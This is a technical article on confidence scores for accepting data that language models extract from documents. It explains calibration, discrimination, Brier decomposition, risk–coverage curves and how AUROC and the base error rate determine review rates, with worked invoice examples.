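# Calibration and Discrimination in Language-Model Confidence Scores for Accepting Extracted Data

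## Confidence scores, calibration and discrimination

Data extraction turns a document into named values, such as the vendor, date and total on an invoice or the findings in a radiology report. Large language models can do this by reading the document and filling in a list of fields. They make mistakes, and a wrong total looks just like a right one, so many systems attach a confidence score to each value. The score should be higher when the value is more likely to be correct. Values with high scores go straight into the database, and a person checks the rest.

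*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which a model extracts four fields from a line of text about a payment of 1,530.00 US dollars to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The model gets the vendor and the currency right, but it gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31, a day that does not exist. The paper's scoring method gives 0.99 to the vendor, 0.98 to the currency, 0.16 to the total and 0.03 to the date. If a company accepted every field that scored 0.9 or more, the vendor and the currency would pass without review, and a clerk would check the total and the date.

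Each value that a model takes from a document is one extraction, which is correct or incorrect when compared with a reference. The cut-off of 0.9 is the threshold, and using it to decide which values to accept and which to review is called selective acceptance. Almost any threshold would work on this invoice because the scores are so far apart. Usually, though, some incorrect extractions score higher than some correct ones, so any threshold will accept some incorrect values, send some correct ones to review, or both.

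Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for a commercial extraction service, says that a field with confidence 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20. It also says that customers can use the score to accept a value automatically or flag it for review. This advice conflates two properties. A score is calibrated if it is accurate as a probability, and it discriminates if it ranks correct extractions above incorrect ones. A score can have either property without the other, and a filter depends on discrimination.

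### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers, and computes a probability for each token as it goes. The most common confidence score combines the probabilities of the tokens that make up the extracted value, usually through their geometric mean:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the value and p_i is the probability of the i-th token. Some systems use the average log-probability without the exponential, which ranks the extractions in the same order. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because one improbable token, such as a misspelled drug name, typically signals an error. For three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the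 arithmetic mean is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.73. However, one improbable token lowers the geometric mean less in a longer value. An account number of ten tokens, nine at 0.99 and one at 0.40, still scores 0.90, even though one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) got a much weaker score when they averaged over everything the model wrote, most of it formatting and a second, longer answer, than when they averaged over the answer field alone. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text was, not whether it is true. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study of invoice fields, Kumar (2026) points out that a model can assign high probabilities to a wrong value when it copies a scanner's misreading. Some providers do not return token probabilities.

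Verbalized confidence needs no such access, since the prompt asks the model for a number. The numbers tend to be round. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 while answering knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values.

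Self-consistency scores a value by running the same request several times and taking the share of runs that return that value, instead of asking the model to rate its own confidence. Kumar used five runs, which cost five times as much as one and can produce only a handful of different scores. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct value, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests that drew 50 samples per question. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer for 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those high-agreement questions.

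A second model can act as a judge that receives the document, the instructions and the extracted values, and returns a score for each field. Goh and Mueller compare scoring every field in one call with making a separate call for each field. The single call is cheaper but performs much worse in their tests, and they suggest that the model spreads its capacity over too many fields. Their own method makes five differently worded calls and averages the results.

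The last approach is to train a classifier on extractions that someone has already marked correct or incorrect. Alves and Vermeersch fitted a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters to the internal state of a small open model at the last token of its answer. Kumar gave a classifier 40 features, including token probabilities, the sharpness of the page image, and whether two differently prompted readings of the document agreed. Once the classifier is trained, computing a score takes little processing. Most of the effort goes into labelling the extractions, and the classifier learns only from the documents they came from.

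### Calibration

A score is calibrated when, for every value p, the extractions that score p are correct a share p of the time. About 80% of the extractions at 0.8 should be correct, and about 60% of those at 0.6. The usual measure of the departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts extractions into M bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

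$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{score}_m\bigr|$$

The table lists ten invented extractions from a batch of invoices, in order of score. Eight are correct and two are wrong, so the base error rate, the share of errors before any filtering, is 20%. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's score.

| Field | Score | Correct? | Share accepted | Errors among accepted |
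|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Vendor | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| Invoice number | 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| Due date | 0.93 | no | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 0.91 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| Invoice date | 0.88 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| Tax | 0.84 | yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| Order number | 0.76 | yes | 80% | 12.5% |
| Delivery address | 0.72 | no | 90% | 22.2% |
| Bank account | 0.65 | yes | 100% | 20% |

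With bins of width 0.1, the top bin holds five extractions with an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.15. The next bin holds two extractions, both correct, with an average score of 0.86, a gap of 0.14. The third holds two with an average score of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.24. The fourth holds one correct extraction with a score of 0.65, a gap of 0.35. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten extractions gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.186. On average, the score differs from the observed accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

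Ten extractions are far too few for a reliable estimate of ECE, and the result depends on where the bin edges fall. Dai and Wang note that rounding makes this worse, because when a model gives nearly all its answers one of two or three scores, most bins are empty or nearly empty. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE that has no bins.

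### Discrimination

Discrimination concerns order alone. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct extractions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold moves. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect extractions,

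$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct one higher} + \tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_+\,n_-}$$

The ten extractions make 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong extraction. Three correct extractions score above the wrong due date at 0.93, and seven score above the wrong delivery address at 0.72. The correct extraction therefore scores higher in ten of the sixteen pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROC values for factual question answering and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85.

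AUROC gives half credit for ties, but the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher than the incorrect one. Read literally, the formula would give a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. The treatment of ties can change the result considerably for scores as coarse as verbalized confidence.

Coarse scores also limit AUROC. In Dai and Wang's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of questions correctly and stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of them. It was right on 79% of those. Accepting only the answers at 100 would therefore send almost a third of the answers to review and lower the error rate by about one point, and no stricter threshold exists. If these figures described a single pool of answers, AUROC could not exceed about 0.6, even with a perfect ranking of everything below 100. Dai and Wang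 report 0.79. Their figures are averages over three test sets, which may explain some of the difference, but the AUROC is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

### Two extreme scores

If all ten extractions were given a score of 0.8 instead, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because eight of the ten are correct. They would also be useless as a filter, because a threshold at or below 0.8 would accept every extraction, including the two errors, and a higher one would accept none. All sixteen pairs of a correct and an incorrect extraction would tie, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant score of 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of the time.

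If each correct extraction instead gets a score of 0.51 and each wrong one gets 0.50, the scores are poorly calibrated, because extractions at 0.51 are always right and those at 0.50 are always wrong. With each value in its own bin, ECE is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.492. A single bin holding both values would give 0.292, so ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Yet a threshold of 0.51 accepts all eight correct extractions and neither of the wrong ones, so AUROC is 1.

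Scores this extreme don't occur in practice, but they show that calibration, whether good or bad, is not evidence of how well a score works as a filter.

Calibration is also easier to fix than discrimination. Recalibration uses labelled data to fit a mapping from raw scores to probabilities, such as the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling. Mapping 0.51 to 1 and 0.50 to 0 would calibrate the second score perfectly, and the same extractions would pass as before if the threshold moved with the scores. Any mapping that always rises with the score preserves the order of the extractions, and therefore AUROC. Isotonic regression may not, because it fits a rising step function that can merge neighbouring scores into ties. No mapping can make the constant 0.8 discriminate, because it has only one value to map. Weather forecasters have long known about this difference. Zhu and Ebert write that statistical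 correction can in principle always fix a forecast's reliability, but cannot improve its ability to separate one situation from another.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposing view, calling ranking "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" than calibration. That is right for someone interpreting a single score, because an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't give the probability that a particular total is correct. But a company that picks its threshold on labelled extractions doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities. It can observe that every extraction scoring 0.51 or higher was correct and set the threshold there. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC over ECE because verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale and self-consistency is a coarse count. ECE treats both as probabilities,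 so it can penalize them even when they rank answers well.

### The Brier score and its three terms

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct extraction and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination at once, which makes it a reasonable summary and a poor diagnosis. In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy showed how to take it apart. Suppose the score takes K distinct values s_k, each on n_k extractions with accuracy a_k, and let a be the accuracy over all extractions. Then

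$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower values are better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination through how far accuracy at each score departs from overall accuracy, and it should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the base error rate, so using a different confidence score doesn't change it.

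Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows why the decomposition works using three Brier scores: one for the original confidence scores, one for recalibrated scores that replace each value with the accuracy observed at that value, and one for a constant equal to the overall accuracy. Reliability is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated one. Resolution is the constant's Brier score minus the recalibrated one. Uncertainty is the constant's Brier score. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the original Brier score because the other terms cancel.

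Applied to the ten extractions, for which uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the measures come out as follows.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten scores in the first table | 0.186 | 0.625 | 0.162 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 for every extraction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 if correct, 0.50 if wrong | 0.492 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.160 |

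The constant ranks first by Brier score and the perfect filter ranks last, so anyone choosing by Brier score would pick the one that cannot filter. In the decomposition, the perfect filter has the highest possible resolution, but its reliability term is large enough to outweigh this in the total score. Alves and Vermeersch measured these terms for real scores and found milder versions of the same pattern.

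In the first row, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.169, but the Brier score is 0.162. The difference arises because the calculation groups scores into bins. If ten extractions had ten different scores, the accuracy at each score would be either 0 or 1, and resolution would be perfect but meaningless. The calculation must therefore group the scores, and Siegert explains that the terms then describe the bin averages rather than the scores themselves.

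Resolution also doesn't depend on whether correct or wrong extractions get the higher scores. Swapping the two values, so that wrong extractions get 0.51 and correct ones 0.50, leaves resolution at 0.16 but lowers AUROC to 0. A threshold between the two values would then accept all the wrong extractions and none of the correct ones.

### Coverage, accepted error rate and AURC

Coverage is the share of extractions that pass the threshold, and the rejection rate is the remaining share, which goes to review. The accepted error rate, which the research literature calls selective risk, is the share of accepted extractions that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the formal definitions. These are the last two columns of the first table.

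In those columns, a threshold of 0.9 sends half the extractions to review but leaves the error rate among accepted extractions unchanged at 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.76 accepts more extractions and reduces the error rate to 12.5%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but only if the extractions it removes are wrong more often than those it keeps.

Plotting accepted error rate against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it is AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that, on a finite sample, AURC is the average of the accepted error rates after accepting the top one, the top two, and so on down to all n. Averaging the last column of the table gives 0.131. Rejecting at random would give 0.20, because random rejection leaves the error rate unchanged at every coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes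 in a study of identifying molecules. The perfect filter gets 0.031 rather than 0 because full coverage includes the two errors.

This floor makes AURC hard to compare across datasets, because a model with fewer errors gets a lower AURC even if its scores rank extractions no better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites evidence that AURC still depends on overall accuracy even after subtracting the best achievable value. AURC is safest for comparing several scores on the same extractions, which is how Kumar uses it.

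An average over all coverages may also include many that a company would never choose. If the company can tolerate at most 15% errors among accepted extractions (its target error rate), it can accept eight of the ten, but with a target of 5% it can accept only three. The size of that drop depends on the whole ranking and the base error rate, and it cannot be calculated from a single area.

### Precision and F1

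Papers on extraction usually report F1, but the right starting point for planning a filter is the base error rate, which is one minus precision. Precision (P) is the share of a model's extractions that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the values in the reference that the model found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

Shrestha and Kim had two models extract findings and anatomical terms from chest X-ray reports. The models' F1 scores were close, at 0.826 for GPT-4.1 and 0.841 for Llama 4 Maverick, but their precision differed more, at 0.798 and 0.865. Before any filtering, about 20% of GPT-4.1's extractions were wrong, compared with 13.5% of Llama's, which is a large difference for anyone who has to get errors down to 10%.

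A filter can only remove extractions. For every 1,000 entities in the reference, GPT-4.1 returned about 856 correct extractions and 217 wrong ones, and missed 144 entities. A perfect filter would remove the 217 wrong extractions and raise precision to 1, but F1 would be only 0.92 because the 144 missed entities never received a score and would stay missing. Llama missed 182, so a perfect filter would raise its F1 only to 0.90. Real filters also reject some correct extractions, which lowers recall unless a reviewer restores them.

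Forms with a fixed list of fields are a partial exception, because a missed value leaves an empty field that the system can score. Microsoft's service does this for table cells. A low score on an empty cell means that a value may be missing, so a person can look for it. When a model returns an open-ended list of findings, a missed finding leaves no empty field to score.

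## How ranking and the base error rate determine the rejection rate

The share of extractions that must go to review depends on the accuracy before filtering, the target error rate, and how well the score ranks correct extractions above incorrect ones, but not on the score's calibration.

### The acceptance condition

Let a be the accuracy before filtering, so that the base error rate is 1 − a, and let α be the target error rate. For a given threshold, T is the share of all correct extractions that score at or above it, and F is the share of all incorrect extractions that do. Correct accepted extractions then make up a fraction aT of everything the model returned, and incorrect accepted ones make up (1 − a)F. Together they are the coverage. The filter meets its target when

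$$\frac{(1-a)F}{aT+(1-a)F}\le\alpha$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in F gives (1 − a)(1 − α)F ≤ aαT, and therefore

$$\frac{T}{F}\ge\frac{(1-a)(1-\alpha)}{a\,\alpha}$$

If F is 0, any threshold that accepts something meets the target. Otherwise, the left side depends on the score and the threshold, and the right side depends only on the base error rate and the target. The right side is the odds of an error before filtering, (1 − a)/a, divided by the odds allowed after filtering, α/(1 − α). With 80% accuracy and a 10% error target, these odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so correct extractions must pass the threshold at a rate at least 2.25 times that of incorrect ones.

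For the ten invoice extractions, a target of 15% requires a ratio of T to F of at least 1.42. The threshold of 0.76 meets this target because it accepts seven of the eight correct extractions and one of the two incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.75. A target of 5% raises the required ratio to 4.75. If either incorrect extraction is accepted, F is at least 0.5 and T would have to be about 2.4 or higher, but T cannot exceed 1. The threshold must therefore be above 0.93, the score of the incorrect due date, which leaves only three accepted extractions.

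The ROC curve plots T against F, so the required ratio is the slope of a straight line through the origin. Points on or above this line meet the target. On the line, correct extractions make up exactly 1 − α of those accepted, so coverage equals aT/(1 − α). The best threshold is at the highest point where the curve meets the line. If the base error rate is below the target, the slope is less than 1 and the system can accept everything. A score with no discrimination follows the diagonal, where T equals F. If the slope exceeds 1, the diagonal lies below the line, so rejecting extractions based on such a score cannot meet the target.

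A perfect ranker accepts every correct extraction before any incorrect one. Its curve runs up the left edge to T = 1 and then across the top, so it meets the line at T = 1 and reaches the largest coverage any score can achieve:

$$\text{maximum coverage}=\frac{a}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{when } \alpha < 1-a$$

With 80% accuracy and a 10% target error rate, a perfect ranker can accept 88.9% of extractions. Out of 100, it accepts the 80 correct ones and about nine of the 20 incorrect ones, because the target allows 10% of accepted items to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the same limit as a bound on accuracy. At any coverage c above the base accuracy a, accuracy among the accepted items cannot exceed a/c, because there are no more correct items to add.

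### Why calibration drops out

A strictly increasing mapping g preserves the order of the extractions, so moving the threshold from τ to g(τ) accepts the same ones. T, F, the ROC curve and the rejection rate at every target do not change. Platt scaling is such a mapping when its fitted curve rises, so it can correct a badly calibrated score without reducing the number of extractions that need review.

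Isotonic regression fitted to the ten extractions gives scores of 1.0 to the top three, 0.8 to the next five and 0.5 to the last two. These scores are perfectly calibrated on this sample. The company can now accept the top three, the top eight or all ten extractions, but it could accept each of those groups before. A mapping with flat stretches can remove thresholds but never add one. AUROC still rises from 0.625 to 0.78, without lowering the rejection rate at any target, because several correct extractions that used to rank below an incorrect one now tie with it, and each tie counts as half.

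All this assumes that the same mapping applies to all extractions. Using separate mappings for, say, dates and totals can change the order in which extractions pass the threshold.

### A worked example

To get from AUROC to a rejection rate, one needs the shape of the whole ROC curve. A common textbook model supposes that the scores of incorrect extractions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of correct extractions follow the same distribution shifted up by d. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and t for the threshold,

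$$T=\Phi(d-t),\qquad F=\Phi(-t),\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

These scores can be negative, which is harmless because only their order matters.

With 80% accuracy and a 10% target again, T must be 2.25 times F. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.742. The threshold that just meets the target is t = 0.80, where T is 0.477 and F is 0.212. Coverage is 0.8 × 0.477/0.9, or 42.4%. About 58 of every 100 extractions are therefore rejected and go to review, and about 42 of those 58 are correct.

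With an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.812 and the threshold t falls to 0.20. The system then accepts 94.6% of correct values (T = 0.946) and 42.1% of errors (F = 0.421). Coverage is therefore 84%, and most of the 16% sent to review are errors. A perfect ranker would reject 11%.

These rejection rates apply even to perfectly calibrated scores. Under the normal model, the probability that an extraction with score s is correct is

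$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left[d\,s-\tfrac{d^2}{2}+\ln\tfrac{a}{1-a}\right]\right)}$$

This is the kind of S-shaped curve that Platt scaling fits. With enough labelled data, a company could calibrate the weaker score perfectly, but it would still have to review 58% of its extractions. The calibrated threshold would be 0.85 rather than 0.90, because the 10% error target applies to the average of all accepted extractions, and most of them score above the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 would give about 7% errors and reject 80% of extractions.

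The table gives the rejection rates for other accuracies and targets under the same model.

| Accuracy before filtering | Target error rate | Required T/F | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5.21 | 93% | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.11 | 50% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.25 | 58% | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% | 4.75 | 92% | 62% | 32% | 16% |
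| 80% | 1% | 24.75 | over 99.9% | 97% | 71% | 19% |
| 60% | 10% | 6.00 | 97% | 76% | 50% | 33% |

At 80% accuracy, lowering the target error rate from 10% to 5% raises the rejection rate of the weakest score from 58% to 92%. A strict target can require a high rejection rate even when accuracy is high. Unless the ranking is perfect, an extractor that is right 95% of the time must reject more of its output to reach a 1% error rate than one that is right 80% of the time must reject to reach 10%.

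Improving the extractor can reduce review more than improving the confidence score. With a 5% target and an AUROC of 0.80, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% cuts the rejection rate from 62% to 23%, whereas raising AUROC to 0.90 instead cuts it only to 32%. This comparison assumes that AUROC stays the same as the extractor improves, but it may not, since the remaining errors could be the hardest to detect.

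The highest rejection rates in the table depend heavily on the normal model because they come from the tail of the distribution, where real scores may differ considerably from the model. T and F also have to be estimated from labelled extractions, so a threshold chosen on a small sample is subject to sampling error.

### How AUROC can mislead

Two scores can have the same AUROC and very different rejection rates. For example, one score might rank 40% of the correct extractions above everything else and order the rest at random. Another might rank 40% of the incorrect extractions below everything else and order the rest at random. Both would have an AUROC of 0.70.

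At 80% accuracy, the score that recognizes safe extractions meets a 10% error target by rejecting 52% of extractions. The score that recognizes obvious mistakes cannot meet that target. Rejecting those mistakes, which make up 8% of all extractions, lowers the error rate among accepted extractions to 13%, but stricter thresholds do not lower it further because the remaining extractions are in random order. With a 15% target, this score rejects only 6% of extractions, as few as a perfect ranker would, while the score that recognizes safe extractions rejects 35%.

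With a strict target, ranking matters most among the highest-scored extractions. Since T cannot exceed 1, F cannot exceed 1 divided by the required ratio. At 80% accuracy and a 1% target, no more than 4% of the incorrect extractions may pass, so only the leftmost 4% of the ROC curve matters. AUROC averages over the whole curve, so it mostly reflects thresholds that the company could never use.

Accuracy and AURC can also hide errors among a model's most confident predictions. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 image classifiers on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it never exceeded 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. AUROC did indicate the problem in this case, since EfficientNet-V2-XL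 had the lowest of all 523. When an application requires a specific accuracy, the paper recommends comparing models by the coverage each can offer at that accuracy, which is the quantity a company with a target error rate needs.

AUROC also leaves out the base error rate. Galil and colleagues discuss an objection from a 2019 paper by Yukun Ding, Liu, Xiong and Shi. Ding and colleagues made a classifier's least confident correct predictions wrong without changing their scores, and AUROC rose although the classifier had only become worse. Similarly, if the bank account, which has the lowest score of the ten extractions, were wrong instead of correct, accuracy would fall from 80% to 70% but AUROC would rise from 0.625 to 0.81. The filter would still accept eight extractions at a 15% target and three at a 5% target.

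Galil and colleagues reply that the construction is artificial, because a real model that changed its answer would normally change its confidence too. They also find almost no correlation (0.03) between accuracy and AUROC across their 523 classifiers, which is good evidence that AUROC has no general bias towards inaccurate models. But AUROC is still not enough to compare two extractors with different error rates, because the acceptance condition also depends on the base error rate.

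### The gap to a perfect ranker

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the shortfall from perfect ranking at each coverage. Their ceiling is 100% accuracy up to coverage a, and a/c beyond it. The selective-classification gap is the ceiling minus the accuracy that the filter actually achieves:

$$\Delta(c)=\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)-\mathrm{acc}_c,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & c\le a\\ a/c & c>a\end{cases}$$

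The top half of the ten extractions is 80% correct, whereas a perfect ranking would make it 100% correct, a gap of 20 points. The gap is 12.5 points at 80% coverage and 11 points at 90%. The average gap over all coverages equals AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranker, which for these extractions is 0.131 − 0.031 = 0.10.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

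The Bayes term covers uncertainty that no model could remove, such as when a smudged digit could equally be a 3 or an 8. The approximation term covers mistakes that a better model would avoid. The statistical term comes from measuring on a finite sample and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The last term covers practical problems, mainly imperfect training and changes in the data after deployment.

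The ranking term is the one that a confidence score controls. Let q be the true probability that an extraction is correct, given everything in the document. An ideal score would accept the extractions with the highest q. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting a different group of the same size:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{best share } c]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{accepted share } c]$$

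Suppose half the extractions have a 95% chance of being correct and the other half have a 65% chance, so overall accuracy is 80%. At 50% coverage, the best possible selection accepts the first half and is 95% accurate. A score that selects at random is 80% accurate, so its ranking term is 15 points. The other 5 points of its 20-point gap from perfect accuracy come from uncertainty that no reordering can remove. Applying a strictly increasing mapping to the scores doesn't change which extractions are accepted at any given coverage, so it changes neither the ranking term nor the total gap.

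The bound needs correcting because its printed formula sets the approximation term to zero whenever a two-class classifier predicts class 1, even if class 0 would have been the better choice. Suppose a classifier always predicts class 1, but the true probability of class 1 is 40% for every input. At 40% coverage, the ceiling is 100% and the accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 60 points. The Bayes term is 40 points and the other two terms that apply with unlimited data are zero, so the bound fails. The bound holds if the approximation term means the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, as the paper's description suggests. But the Bayes and approximation terms then already add up to the accepted error rate, which the gap can never exceed. The five terms are therefore more useful for listing the causes of the gap than for measuring how much each contributes. The argument about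 monotone recalibration doesn't depend on the bound, since it follows from the accepted group staying the same.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested the argument on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by comparing ordinary confidence scores with temperature-scaled ones for three neural networks. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a fitted constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because an average can reorder the predictions. They found the same pattern in a small test of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions.

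Their comparison of two sizes of Gemma 3 is weaker evidence about ranking. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 59.6% for the 4B model to 74.5% for the 12B model, and the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082. But in this range, the average gap shrinks as accuracy rises even if the ranking does not improve. For a score with no discrimination, the gap equals −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, which gives 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger one. The smaller model's gap was 35% of its no-discrimination value, and the larger model's was 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figure was 35% for both. The larger model made fewer errors, but by this measure its confidence scores were no better at identifying them.

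The same problem affects the split of MMLU by difficulty. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A model that answered 98% of the easy questions correctly would have a gap of about 0.02 even if its scores were random.

### The disagreement over recalibration

Earlier experiments on image classifiers seem to contradict the claim that recalibration does not change ranking, and their results conflict. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting errors, but Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC.

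Most of the methods in the first group of tests change how the network learns. Label smoothing, for example, trains it towards slightly less certain answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, label smoothing lowered one network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered AUROC to 0.869. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, lowered ECE to 1.6% with almost no change in AUROC. The AUROC losses were smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for the same type of network.

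Zhu and colleagues trace the loss to correct predictions that become underconfident. Label smoothing lowers the average confidence, bringing it closer to the average accuracy, but it also pushes the scores of correct predictions down among those of incorrect ones. A later paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports similar harm from many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These results are consistent with the invariance of ranking, because retraining produces a different model with different scores. But a lower ECE after retraining does not guarantee that the filter still works as well.

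Temperature scaling is closer to adjusting an extraction score, since it changes the outputs of a finished network. Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly harmed error detection when they fitted the temperature on validation data, and that the improvement was negligible even when they fitted it on the test data. Galil and colleagues found improvements for most of their 523 classifiers, but those that received a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature above 1 makes a network less confident, so it is the usual correction for overconfidence. The two results may be compatible if the networks that Zhu and colleagues tested were overconfident, as they say modern networks generally are.

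Temperature scaling can reorder predictions only because the confidence in the top class also depends on the raw outputs for the other classes. In a three-class example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3, so the second input then ranks higher.

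Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. That argument understates the effect, because the order stays changed beyond the tie, so every pair that ties between 1 and the fitted temperature is swapped at the fitted temperature. How often this happens has to be measured, and it may differ between the 100 classes in their main tests and the 1,000 in ImageNet. Rabanser's thesis had listed temperature scaling among the monotone methods that cannot reduce the gap, but the paper with Papernot treats it separately and allows for small improvements.

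For extracted data, the effect of temperature on ranking depends on where it is applied. Once a system has reduced each extraction to one number, dividing the log-odds of that number by a positive constant cannot change the order. The order can change if the temperature is applied to the model's raw token outputs before the system averages them into a score. A new order helps only if it adds information about which predictions are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot cite tests in which vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts each class separately, consistently lowered AUROC.

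### What published AUROC values imply

Yona and colleagues simulated how many correct answers must be discarded to reduce errors when a model's confidence scores only weakly separate correct from incorrect answers to factual questions. They drew 25,000 scores for a model with a 25% error rate from two overlapping distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. They then calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which left a calibration error of only about 0.014. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. That share was about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

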